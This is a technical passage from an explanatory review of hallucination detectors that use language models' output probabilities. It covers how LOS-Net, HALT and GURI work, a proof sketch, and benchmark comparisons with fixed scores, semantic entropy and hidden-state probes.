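Now suppose that the software had picked a different token at the last step. The distribution at a step doesn't depend on which token the software then picks, so the sorted values would be the same for "In 1887", "In 1889" and "In 1888". Only the encoding of the last step would change:

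| Last token | p | Rank | Rescaled rank | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 0.40 | 0 | −1 | (−0.40, 0.40) |
| 89 | 0.35 | 1 | −0.5 | (−0.18, 0.35) |
| 88 | 0.10 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0.10) |

LOS-Net needs the encoding to give the three answers different scores, but those scores can still be wrong. The right answer, 1889, has a lower probability and a worse rank than 1887, so a detector that had learned to associate lower-ranked answers with hallucination would flag 1889 before 1887.

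With a realistic vocabulary, the rank may carry less information than it does here. If the scaling is linear over 100,000 tokens, ranks 0 and 1 are only 0.00002 apart. The network can still identify a runner-up by comparing pᵢ with the first value in the sorted row.

### From rows to one score

LOS-Net multiplies each sorted row by a table of learned weights, W, which condenses the 1,000 values into a shorter list. It then appends the rank encoding to that list. In the toy example there is nothing to condense, so the third row would become (0.40, 0.35, 0.10, −0.40, 0.40).

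These rows go into a very small transformer, the same kind of network that large language models use, with one or two layers and about a million parameters. The network adds a learned list of numbers to each row to mark its position, so unlike the two simpler detectors, it can treat the first token of an answer differently from the last. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every row with a weighted average of information from all the rows, using weights that depend on what the rows contain. The effect of a low probability can therefore depend on the rest of the answer. For instance, the network could learn to discount an uncertain first word and to give more weight to an uncertain word in the middle of a confident sentence.

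An extra row at the start, which doesn't correspond to any token, gathers information from the other rows. A final set of weights turns that row into a single score.

The network is trained with binary cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the true label. For a hallucinated answer, the loss is 0.22 if the network gives hallucination a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gives a probability of 0.2. Bar-Shalom and colleagues train for up to 300 passes over the 10,000 labelled answers for each dataset, or up to 500 on one dataset, and stop early if accuracy on validation data hasn't improved for 30 passes.

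This took between 4 and 18 minutes on a single graphics processor for each of six pairs of dataset and language model. Those times cover only the version that did best on the validation data. Finding that version required trying 16 combinations of settings for two of the datasets and more for the third, so the whole process takes longer, though hardly more than a day on the same hardware.

LOS-Net scores an answer in about 0.00003 seconds once the probabilities are available. Mistral 7B took 1.93 seconds on average to write one answer on a server with eight such processors. Semantic entropy needs ten answers, which would take about 19 seconds, several hundred thousand times as long as LOS-Net's scoring. Almost all the extra work LOS-Net requires is therefore in labeling answers for training.

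### Fixed scores as gated sums

To prove that LOS-Net can approximate the simple fixed scores, Bar-Shalom and colleagues first write them in a common form, which they call a gated scoring function. It has three parts:

- κᵢ, a confidence value for each token
- T, a threshold for the whole answer
- gᵢ, the amount that token i adds to the score if it passes the threshold

The score is the sum of gᵢ over all tokens with κᵢ ≥ T. All three parts (gᵢ, κᵢ and T) may depend on the sorted distributions and the chosen-token probabilities.

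| Fixed score | κᵢ | T | gᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 1 | 0 | pᵢ / N |
| Minimum probability | −pᵢ | −(smallest p) | pᵢ |
| Maximum probability | pᵢ | largest p | pᵢ |
| Min-K% | −pᵢ | −(m-th smallest p) | ln pᵢ / m |

For the mean, every token passes because 1 is greater than 0. For the minimum, a token passes only if −pᵢ is at least −(smallest p), so pᵢ can't be larger than the smallest probability in the answer. In the Collins answer, the threshold is −0.40. The token "The" has a confidence value of −0.95 and fails, as do the next six tokens. "Collins" has exactly −0.40 and passes, so the sum is 0.40. If two tokens tied for the lowest probability, both would pass and the sum would be 0.80, so the proof assumes no ties.

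Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least probable K% of the tokens. (This K is unrelated to the K in top-K, and m is K% of the answer's length, rounded up.) People usually use it to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, the other task LOS-Net was designed for. With K at 25%, the score covers two of the eight tokens in each example answer. It is −0.51 for Collins and −0.55 for Shelley, so the correct answer looks slightly more suspicious. With K at 12.5%, it covers one token and ranks the answers in the same order as the minimum does.

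The class of gated scoring functions includes many more scores than these examples. Mean token entropy belongs to it, with every token passing and gᵢ equal to the entropy of step i divided by N. Because gᵢ may depend on the whole answer, practically any formula f that uses only these inputs also belongs, with every token passing and gᵢ equal to f / N. The scores outside the class need information that LOS-Net doesn't receive. TokenSAR and claim-conditioned probability need the words themselves, and semantic entropy needs more answers from the model.

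### How the proof works

The theorem assumes a maximum answer length, N_max, and a maximum vocabulary size. For any gated scoring function R on a bounded set of inputs and any margin of error ε, however small, there are weights for which the total difference between LOS-Net's output and R is less than ε. This total is the absolute difference integrated over all inputs in the set. The functions must also meet some technical conditions, which ordinary formulas do.

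The proof in the paper by Bar-Shalom and colleagues runs roughly as follows.

1. **Remove the preprocessing.** Set K to the size of the vocabulary, so that nothing is cut off. Choose W so that it leaves the rows unchanged, set w₁ to 0 and set w₂ to 1. The transformer then receives the complete sorted distributions and the chosen-token probabilities.
2. **Smooth the gate.** Each token's term in the sum can jump when the token crosses the threshold, and the known results on transformers concern functions without jumps. But a function with jumps can be replaced by a continuous one that differs from it only slightly in total. For each token, choose a replacement with an error below ε / (2 N_max).
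3. **Approximate the smooth version.** A theorem that Yun and colleagues proved in 2019 states that a transformer can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded, closed set. Choose one whose error is again below ε / (2 N_max) for each token.
4. **Add up the tokens.** The last stage of LOS-Net can sum the results for the separate tokens. There are at most N_max of them, each with two errors below ε / (2 N_max), so the total error is below ε.

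As an example of the second step, suppose a gate adds 1 to the score if a token's probability is at most 0.5 and adds nothing otherwise. A continuous replacement could equal 1 up to 0.5, fall in a straight line to 0 at 0.51, and remain 0 after that. It differs from the gate only between 0.5 and 0.51, and the total error is the area of a triangle, 0.005. A steeper slope can make this error as small as desired.

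### What the theorem leaves open

Just above 0.5, the replacement gate still gives almost 1 where the true gate gives 0, however steep the slope. This is why the theorem limits the total error rather than the largest error. Bar-Shalom and colleagues point out that jumps in gated scoring functions rule out a general worst-case guarantee. The problem is less serious for the familiar scores. The minimum, for example, changes gradually as the probabilities change, even though its gates switch from one token to another, but a count of tokens below 0.5 does jump. The total error also weights all possible inputs equally, and real answers are only a small part of them, so a small total error doesn't guarantee a small error on real answers.

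The proof assumes access to the whole vocabulary, but this is a smaller gap between proof and practice than the size of the network. The mean, minimum, maximum and Min-K% depend only on the chosen-token probabilities, which LOS-Net receives whatever K is. Entropy computed from the top K probabilities omits the tail of the distribution, but the tail usually contributes very little entropy. The proof places no limit on the network's size, while the real LOS-Net has at most two layers.

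A more important limitation is that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The minimum may be hard to learn because it depends on a single token, while attention computes averages. Suppose a trained network gives the least probable token an attention score 5 points above all the others. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so that token receives 95% of the attention in an answer of 8 tokens, 60% in one of 100 tokens and only 13% in one of 1,000.

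*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution eventually happens in every network made only of standard attention and simple feed-forward layers, if its inputs come from a fixed vocabulary. LOS-Net's inputs are continuous numbers, but they are bounded, which also limits how far one attention score can exceed the others. The two theorems are compatible because the LOS-Net theorem fixes the maximum length first, and one can then choose weights that make the gap between scores large enough for that length. Training on short answers puts little pressure on the network to develop such a gap.

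The effect can be large in practice. In a task from *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a network must find the highest-priority item in a set and name its class. A published network with standard attention was right on only 22.6% of sets with 4,096 items. A modified attention layer, trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, was right on at least 99.95% at every size up to 16,384. So the failure comes from the usual form of attention and can be avoided. Neither paper tested hallucination detectors, and most answers in question-answering datasets are far shorter than 4,096 tokens, so LOS-Net probably suffers much less there. A detector trained on one-line replies and applied to long reports would be at greater risk, partly because training would never have adjusted its markers for the later positions.

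The theorem also doesn't show how a trained LOS-Net will behave on unfamiliar data. Training selects weights that fit the available labels, and very different rules can fit the same labels. For example, the number of tokens in an answer is a gated scoring function in which every token passes the gate and adds 1. If the hallucinated answers in a training set are longer than the correct ones, a network that has learned to count tokens may fit the labels as well as one that has learned to find the least certain token. The theorem covers both networks, but only the second would have much chance of working on a dataset where the correct answers are longer.

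## How much does training gain on familiar data?

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared LOS-Net with fixed scores on three tasks, largely following the set-up of *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. All the tests were in-distribution.

- **HotpotQA** has questions that require combining several facts. The dataset also supplies Wikipedia passages, but here the model had to answer from memory.
- **Movies** asks who played a given character in a given film.
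- **IMDB** asks whether a film review is positive or negative. The prompt includes one solved example so that the model uses the permitted labels.

The answers came from Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, giving nine combinations of model and dataset. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a separate LOS-Net for each combination on 10,000 labelled answers and tested it on 10,000 more (7,857 for Movies). Their fixed scores are the mean, minimum and maximum of the chosen-token probabilities, and the same three statistics for logits. The table shows the best of these six scores for each combination, with AUROC multiplied by 100.

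| Model and dataset | Best fixed score | P(True) | Semantic entropy | LOS-Net | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 63.0 (mean probability) | 54.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 57.0 (mean logit) | 62.0 | 62.4 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| Mistral, Movies | 66.0 (minimum logit) | 62.0 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 67.0 (minimum logit) | 55.0 | 65.6 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
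| Llama, IMDB | 73.0 (mean probability) | 60.0 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 81.0 |
| Llama, Movies | 75.0 (mean logit) | 66.0 | 72.3 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 67.5 (mean probability) | – | – | 73.7 | – |
| Qwen, IMDB | 74.8 (mean logit) | – | – | 88.2 | – |
| Qwen, Movies | 74.2 (mean probability) | – | – | 88.0 | – |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues give the Qwen results in an appendix, without figures for P(True), semantic entropy or probes.

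LOS-Net beat the best fixed score in all nine cases. On Mistral's HotpotQA answers, it raised AUROC from 63 to 73. That is a useful improvement, but when a hallucinated answer is paired with a correct one, LOS-Net still ranks the two wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

### How much IMDB matters

LOS-Net beats the best fixed score by an average of 13.2 points across the six combinations of model (Mistral or Llama) and dataset, or 6.0 points without IMDB. The gain is 37.7 points on Mistral's IMDB answers but only 2.4 on Llama's Movies answers. The paper reports only the individual results, and the averages are calculated from its tables.

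Including Qwen changes the averages to 12.5 points with IMDB and 7.4 points without IMDB. Much of the 7.4-point average comes from Qwen's answers on Movies, where LOS-Net gained 13.8 points.

IMDB is an unusual test of hallucination detection because every answer should contain one of two labels, and a network can learn that format. A gain of 6 or 7 points better reflects LOS-Net's improvement on factual questions than the overall average does.

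### Training or extra information?

LOS-Net has two advantages over these fixed scores. It learns from labelled answers, and it receives the next-token distributions as well as the chosen-token probabilities. To separate the effects of these advantages, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network and a transformer like the one in LOS-Net, both of which receive only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks. They searched the same grid of settings for all three designs.

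In the table below, "gain from training" is the difference between the best fixed score and the better of these two networks. "Gain from distributions" is the difference between that network and LOS-Net.

| Model and dataset | Feed-forward network | Transformer | Gain from training | Gain from distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 68.9 | 69.7 | +6.7 | +3.2 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 90.7 | 89.6 | +33.7 | +4.0 |
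| Mistral, Movies | 66.0 | 67.9 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 64.5 | 66.7 | −0.3 | +5.9 |
| Llama, IMDB | 88.7 | 85.5 | +15.7 | +1.9 |
| Llama, Movies | 73.3 | 75.9 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 71.4 | 69.3 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Qwen, IMDB | 84.7 | 87.7 | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Qwen, Movies | 78.1 | 77.4 | +3.9 | +9.9 |

On IMDB, nearly all the gain comes from training on the chosen tokens, which adds 20.8 points on average, while the distributions add 2.1. On the other two datasets, which contain factual questions, training adds 2.8 points on average and the distributions add 4.5. The extra information therefore seems to matter at least as much as the training for factual questions.

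A network that could in principle imitate many simple rules didn't reliably outperform them. Llama's HotpotQA answers are the clearest example. With 10,000 labels but no distributions, the better network scored 66.7, slightly below the 67.0 that the minimum logit scored without training. The network did beat the rules based on probabilities, the best of which scored 61.0.

The smallest differences in the table could be due to chance. Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran each network with three random seeds, and LOS-Net's results for Qwen on IMDB had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, more than the 0.5 points that the distributions seem to add. The transformer's results for Qwen on Movies varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, but the gain from distributions there is probably too large to be due to chance.

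Ranks probably contributed little. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, the language models generated the most probable token at each step. If Bar-Shalom and colleagues kept that setting, every chosen token had a rank of 0, and the two smaller networks had only the probabilities to learn from.

### Methods that run the language model again

Semantic entropy, the strongest method that needs no training, beat the best fixed score in four of the six combinations of model and dataset tested, including all three with Mistral. LOS-Net scored higher than semantic entropy in all six, by an average of 11.2 points, or 4.9 without IMDB. The gap was smallest on Mistral's Movies answers, at 2.0 points.

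An operator who has no labels could reasonably prefer semantic entropy, but it requires generating ten answers to each question. Outside IMDB, it beat the best fixed score by only 1.2 points on average, which is a small gain for that much computation.

P(True) did badly, scoring between 54 and 66 in all cases and beating the best fixed score only on Mistral's IMDB answers. Its prompt contained only the question and the proposed answer, without the solved examples or sampled answers that had helped in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments.

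### Comparison with hidden-state probes

Bar-Shalom and colleagues include hidden-state probes only for reference. By their count, LOS-Net did better than the probes in two of the six combinations, about as well in three, and clearly worse on Llama's HotpotQA answers. Without IMDB, the probe leads by an average of 1.2 points. It would be impressive for a detector that receives only output probabilities to come this close to one that reads internal states.

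But the probe in this comparison is fairly weak. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* tests probes at several positions. Each is a logistic regression on the activations at one token in one layer, with the layer chosen on validation data. The LOS-Net paper's figures match those for the probe at the last token of the response in five cases and at the token before it in the sixth. Probes at other positions worked better, especially at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

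| Model and dataset | LOS-Net | Probe near end of response | Probe at end of question | Probe at exact answer | Best fixed score on exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 72.9 | 73 | 80 | 85 | 77 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 94.7 | 92 | 96 | 97 | 87 |
| Mistral, Movies | 72.2 | 72 | 74 | 81 | 74 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 72.6 | 77 | 78 | 83 | 76 |
| Llama, IMDB | 90.6 | 81 | 87 | 96 | 88 |
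| Llama, Movies | 77.4 | 78 | 76 | 85 | 77 |

The probe at the exact answer beats LOS-Net in every row, by about 8 points on average. Even a probe at the end of the question, which reads the model's state before the model has written anything, beats LOS-Net in four of the six rows. So internal states seem to contain useful information that LOS-Net doesn't extract from the output probabilities.

The last column weakens the case for LOS-Net more, because its scores have no trained weights. On Mistral's HotpotQA answers, the minimum logit scored 61 over the full response and 77 over the exact answer alone. Outside IMDB, the best score restricted to the exact answer beat LOS-Net in three of four cases and nearly tied in the other. Knowing where the answer is may therefore help as much as training on 10,000 labels.

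Finding the exact answer takes extra work, though. For open-ended questions, the software first searched the response for the known correct answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. If that failed, it prompted Mistral 7B up to five times to extract the answer. It dropped questions for which it found no valid answer. In a separate check on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the language models extracted answers from their own responses between 95% and 99% of the time, so a version that doesn't use the correct answer looks feasible. It would need at least one more model run per response, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues left methods that need extra runs out of their comparison because they wanted a fast detector.

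ACT-ViT, a newer and more elaborate hidden-state detector, uses activations from many layers and tokens at once. According to *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), it stores 106 to 122 gigabytes for 99,600 TriviaQA responses, or a little over a megabyte each. The top ten probabilities at each step of a 100-token response take up about 4 kilobytes. A full comparison between grey-box and white-box detectors would have to include newer designs like this one and their storage requirements.

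### Results on newer language models

Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the comparison with fixed scores on newer models, in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*. They mainly study a new detector that also uses the identity of the candidate tokens, but they include LOS-Net and a fixed score as baselines. They used HotpotQA, TriviaQA and NQ-WC, which pairs real search queries with a relevant Wikipedia passage.

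They chose the fixed score more realistically than in the tables above. For each combination, they used validation data to pick the best-performing score from the mean, minimum or maximum of the probabilities or log-probabilities, then applied that score to the test answers.

| Dataset | Language model | Fixed score | LOS-Net | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ministral 3 8B | 65.0 | 70.7 | +5.7 |
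| HotpotQA | Gemma 4 12B | 61.1 | 74.1 | +13.0 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 80.5 | +19.5 |
| NQ-WC | Ministral 3 8B | 59.3 | 65.0 | +5.7 |
| NQ-WC | Gemma 4 12B | 55.3 | 65.9 | +10.6 |
| NQ-WC | Llama 3.2 3B | 53.3 | 63.4 | +10.1 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 3 8B | 64.4 | 73.9 | +9.5 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 4 12B | 67.3 | 77.8 | +10.5 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 77.6 | +22.6 |

Without IMDB, LOS-Net averages 72.1 and the fixed score 60.2, a gain of 11.9 points. LOS-Net used only the top ten candidate tokens at each step. Its figures are also averages over 36 training runs with different settings and seeds, so they aren't inflated by picking the best run.

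However, the experiment probably makes the fixed scores look worse than they are. Goldshtein and colleagues turned off the rule that normally stops a model when it has finished, so every response ran to exactly 100 tokens. The detectors received all 100, including anything the model wrote after its answer.

Suppose a doubtful ten-token answer has a mean probability of 0.70, a confident one has 0.95, and the 90 tokens that follow average 0.90 in both cases. The full responses then average 0.88 and 0.905, so the difference shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025, and variation in the later tokens could easily hide it. LOS-Net has position markers, so it can learn to give the most weight to the beginning. Goldshtein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of stopping at the normal point, so it's unclear how much of the 11.9 points would remain.

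The labels have problems too. A response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere in its 100 tokens, even if the match came after the model had finished answering. A short reference such as "no" would also match inside "know". On NQ-WC, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* had found that text matching marked some correct answers as wrong, and used a language model as judge instead. Goldshtein and colleagues used text matching on this dataset too, which may partly explain why both methods scored lowest on it.

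LOS-Net also averaged 67.4 over the same three datasets on GPT-4.1, a commercial model that reveals only its top candidate tokens. The paper reports no fixed score for GPT-4.1, so the gain from training is unknown for this model.

### How fair are these comparisons?

The most obvious imbalance is in the number of labels each method used. LOS-Net trained on thousands of labelled answers for each combination, while a fixed score can be calculated without any. Even the fixed score that Goldshtein and colleagues selected on validation data required only about 2,000 labels. LOS-Net used those same labels to choose which version of each trained network to keep, and roughly 8,000 more for training. We can't tell from these results how LOS-Net would do with 200 labels, which is closer to what many operators could collect.

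The first table, by contrast, understates the gain from training, because it uses the test results to pick the best fixed score for each combination. An operator would have to choose a score beforehand. On the four Mistral and Llama combinations outside IMDB, LOS-Net leads the best fixed score for each by an average of 6.0 points. If one fixed score has to serve for all four, the average lead is 7.5 points over the minimum logit and 9.3 over the mean probability. A bad choice can lose far more points. On Qwen's Movies answers, the mean probability reached 74.2 and the minimum probability only 44.7, which is worse than guessing.

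The figures for fixed scores, P(True) and probes on Mistral and Llama are identical to those in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, including the error margins. Bar-Shalom and colleagues probably reused them, so they may have tested LOS-Net on slightly different answers. Their appendix also names version 0.2 of Mistral but links to version 0.3. These issues could hardly explain a gain of 10 points, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two points.

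The two studies aren't independent either, because Guy Bar-Shalom, Fabrizio Frasca and Haggai Maron worked on both. The second study presents a detector meant to beat LOS-Net, so they had little incentive to exaggerate LOS-Net's results in it, but weak results for the fixed score wouldn't hurt their argument. The benchmark by Li and colleagues can't serve as an outside check because it includes no trained grey-box detector.

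Both studies also lack a fixed score, such as entropy, that uses the rival tokens, so some of what LOS-Net gains from the distributions might be available without training. The closest evidence from another team is the TriviaQA experiment by Moslonka and colleagues, in which a trained detector with 31 weights beat an untrained entropy score by 4 to 9 points. LOS-Net's gain outside IMDB is about the same size, though LOS-Net is a much larger detector.

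## Which part of the output carries the extra signal?

On factual questions, LOS-Net gained at least as much from the next-token distributions as from training on the chosen tokens. A sequence of these distributions contains several kinds of information, so researchers have varied how many alternatives a detector receives at each step, whether it can use the order of the steps, and whether its input identifies the alternative words.

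### How many alternatives are enough?

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net on Mistral's HotpotQA answers with five values of K.

| K | Average probability held by the top K | AUROC × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.49% | 71.8 |
| 50 | 99.80% | 71.9 |
| 100 | 99.85% | 72.3 |
| 500 | 99.99% | 72.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 72.9 |

The transformer that received only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks scored 69.7 on the same answers. So the distributions add 3.2 points, of which 2.1 come from the top ten candidates and only 1.1 from the next 990.

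This is mostly because candidates below the top ten share, on average, about half a percent of the probability (second column), so they can hardly change the shape of the distribution. But the average can hide exceptions. If the top ten hold all the probability at 19 steps of a 20-token answer and 90% at the other, the average is still 99.5%. The missing 10% would then be at the step where the model was least certain, which may be why a larger K still helps a little.

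Shapiro and colleagues found that the effect in HALT is larger when K is small. HALT's K includes the chosen token, so with K = 1 it receives no alternatives. The scores below are macro-F1 on all test answers pooled.

| K | Macro-F1 | Probability held by the top K in 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 0.635 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 0.658 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 0.661 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 0.670 | 95–99.7% |

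The first nine alternatives add 0.065 to HALT's score, and the next ten add only 0.012. Random guessing scores 0.507 on this test, so the alternatives nearly double HALT's margin over it, from 0.086 to 0.163.

A limit of 20 candidates therefore does little harm, but some interfaces now return far fewer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4 and received one. With that interface, LOS-Net and HALT would have only the chosen tokens to work with. Pawar and colleagues' untrained token score still averaged an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-5.4 across seven datasets, but it uses ten responses per question on six datasets and twenty on the seventh. Repeated sampling can reveal alternatives that the interface hides, but it requires generating ten or twenty times as many responses.

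### How HALT works

HALT treats an answer as a time series, a set of measurements taken at successive steps. At each step it receives 20 log-probabilities, one for the chosen token and 19 for the most probable alternatives. It then calculates five more numbers from them:

- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
- the rank of the chosen token
- the entropy of the 20 candidates, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1
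- the entropy of the alternatives alone, rescaled in the same way
- the change since the previous step in the binary entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the chosen token's rescaled probability

We can illustrate what these numbers measure with the last two steps of "In 1887", the wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower. We use three candidates per step instead of 20 to keep the example small.

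| Feature | "18" (0.96, 0.02, 0.01) | "87" (0.40, 0.35, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −2.85 | −1.42 |
| Rank of chosen token | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of all candidates | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Entropy of alternatives | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Change in binary entropy | −0.12 | +0.56 |

The jump of 0.56 marks the point where the model became unsure. The average log-probability is higher at the uncertain step because a confident model gives its alternatives tiny probabilities, whose very negative logarithms pull the average down. Shapiro and colleagues mistakenly describe this feature as high when the model is confident, but the mistake is harmless because training determines whether high or low values count as suspicious.

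The resulting 25 numbers per step go into a recurrent network, which processes the steps one at a time and keeps a running memory. HALT uses a type called a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. In its usual form, it updates each number h in the memory by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · cₜ,

where cₜ is a proposed new value and zₜ is a gate between 0 and 1. Both depend on the current step and the old memory. If the gate stays at 0.05 and the proposed value at 0, a memory of 1 will have faded only to 0.60 after ten steps. A moment of doubt can therefore affect how the network treats many later tokens. HALT stacks five layers of these units, and each layer runs through the answer both forwards and backwards.

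The GRU produces a vector of 512 numbers for each token in the answer. HALT keeps the 15% of vectors with the largest overall size (the square root of the sum of their squared numbers) and averages them. A final set of weights turns the average into one score.

Shapiro and colleagues designed this pooling rule to stop ordinary tokens from masking a short burst of uncertainty, but it made little difference. Averaging all the steps instead lowered macro-F1 on validation data by 1.8 points, and varying the share of steps kept from 5% to 50% changed it by at most 0.8 points. The GRU may have spread the important information across many steps before the pooling.

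The five extra features add no new information, since HALT could in principle compute them from the 20 log-probabilities, but they improved training, raising macro-F1 from 0.616 to 0.670. The entropy of the alternatives gave the largest increase, 0.029. The entropy of all the candidates gave only 0.003, but Shapiro and colleagues added it after the closely related entropy of the alternatives.

They also estimated each input's influence by multiplying its value by the rate at which the score changes with it. By this measure, the log-probabilities of the 4th, 15th and 17th alternatives influenced the score more than the chosen token's did. That would fit the idea that the shape of the whole distribution matters. But unlikely alternatives have large negative log-probabilities, so the multiplication may exaggerate their influence.

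### Does the order of the steps matter?

Shapiro and colleagues trained other detectors on the same answers. Two received only statistics summarising the whole answer, while the rest received every step.

| Detector | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | summary statistics | 0.418 |
| Logistic regression | summary statistics | 0.430 |
| Recurrent network without gates | every step | 0.551 |
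| Convolutional network | every step | 0.565 |
| GRU, forwards only | every step | 0.600 |
| LOS-Net, re-implemented | every step | 0.613 |
| Plain transformer | every step | 0.618 |
| LSTM (another gated recurrent network) | every step | 0.655 |
| HALT | every step | 0.670 |

Every detector that received the individual steps beat both detectors that received summaries by at least 0.12. Labels alone were not enough to make summary statistics work on this benchmark.

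Still, the table probably understates how much information the summaries contain. Both summary-based classifiers scored below the 0.507 of random guessing. This can happen when a classifier gives nearly every answer the same verdict, even if its scores rank the answers fairly well. AUROC would have been a better test because it measures that ranking. In the TriviaQA experiment by Moslonka and colleagues, a logistic regression on averages and maxima reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86. However, their test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, while HALT's test also includes six groups of tasks that the detectors never trained on.

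The 0.057 difference between HALT and LOS-Net also calls for some caution, because Shapiro and colleagues built their own version of LOS-Net, with K = 20 and about five times as many weights as the original. They retuned it after a poor first attempt, but LOS-Net's designers might have got better results from it.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of order. A detector that receives every step can find the single most doubtful token, which an average hides, without using the token's position in the answer. Shapiro and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which is to shuffle the steps and retrain the detector.

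*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports such a test on a related task. Its detector labels each word of a RAGTruth response as hallucinated or not, using 33 features per word. Twenty describe the text, for example, whether the word occurs in the source document. Seven come from a model that judges whether the document supports the sentence, and six come from the probabilities of a small outside model, TinyLlama.

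| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single words | 0.730 |
| Feed-forward network on single words | 0.765 |
| GRU on shuffled words | 0.791 |
| GRU on words in order | 0.840 |

The correct order adds 0.049, or 44% of the total gain over logistic regression. This could be an underestimate, because the shuffled version still has some information about order. Some of the 33 features are running averages over earlier words, and others record a word's position.

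The result may not carry over to HALT, for two reasons. First, most of the useful features here aren't probabilities. In a single run, the GRU scored 0.832 with the text features alone and 0.845 with all 33 features. Second, hallucinated words tend to follow one another. The next word is hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated word, compared with 0.6% after an ordinary word. A word's neighbours are therefore excellent evidence about that word, but they are less useful to a detector that gives one verdict on a whole answer.

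Snel and Oh found that entropy picks out the first token of a hallucinated passage far better than the tokens after it, both for the first such passage in a response and for later ones. This helps explain why memory is valuable, because a detector with memory can use the signal from the first token to flag the rest of the passage. Within individual responses, however, the first token's AUROC varied widely, so this signal is often missing.

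One high entropy value could be enough to judge the whole answer, and taking the maximum entropy would find it without using token order. Order should help more in deciding whether a high value matters, since uncertainty about the first word is often only uncertainty about phrasing. This is a plausible reason for HALT's advantage, but nobody has yet measured how much of the advantage depends on it.

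Detectors also perform better when they process the answer in both directions. HALT's forwards-only version scored 0.600, and Itkin's GRU fell from 0.840 to 0.802 without the backward direction. But a two-way detector needs the complete answer, so it can't stop a model partway through a false statement.

### What the probabilities leave out

Suppose a model describes a mouse as "big", with a probability of 0.55, and its main alternative, at 0.40, is either "small" or "huge". The model is unsure of the facts in the first case but only of the wording in the second. If the other probabilities also match, LOS-Net and HALT receive the same numbers in both cases.

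Goldshtein and colleagues, whose example this is, state the problem in general terms. Let O be the full record of an answer, with all the candidate tokens and their probabilities, and let π(O) be the probabilities without the tokens. If two records O and O′ have π(O) = π(O′), then any detector h that uses only probabilities must give

h(π(O)) = h(π(O′)).

A larger network or more labels can't help the detector distinguish the two answers, because its input is the same for both. It will always give them the same score, even if one is correct and the other is hallucinated.

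Claim-conditioned probability, one of the fixed scores, avoids this problem by using a separate language model to compare the meanings of the candidates. Goldshtein and colleagues' detector, GURI, instead gives LOS-Net's network a code for each token:

1. The software keeps the text of the chosen token and of the ten most probable candidates at each step.
2. It splits each text into the tokens of one fixed model, Phi-4-mini, so that a word gets the same code whichever language model wrote it.
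3. Each of these tokens has a code of 3,072 random numbers, drawn once and never changed. If a text splits into several tokens, the software averages their codes. It then rescales the result to a standard length.
4. A small network combines the code with the token's log-probability and outputs a single number.
5. These numbers take the place of the probabilities in LOS-Net's input, and the rest works as before.

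Random codes of this size are easy to tell apart. The cosine similarity of two codes is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.02, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. But the codes don't encode meaning, so "huge" is no closer to "big" than "small" is.

GURI beat LOS-Net in all nine combinations of language model and dataset, raising the average AUROC from 72.1 to 79.1.

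| Dataset | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7 → 77.2 | 74.1 → 83.9 | 80.5 → 86.4 | +7.4 |
| NQ-WC | 65.0 → 73.3 | 65.9 → 78.2 | 63.4 → 73.1 | +10.1 |
| TriviaQA | 73.9 → 76.0 | 77.8 → 81.8 | 77.6 → 82.0 | +3.5 |

On GPT-4.1, the average score rose from 67.4 to 71.8. Scores rose by 5.9 points on HotpotQA and 8.1 on NQ-WC, but fell by 0.7 on TriviaQA. The commercial interface is the stricter test because it is limited to ten candidates, so the log-probabilities can't be standardised using the whole vocabulary, as the software did for the open models.

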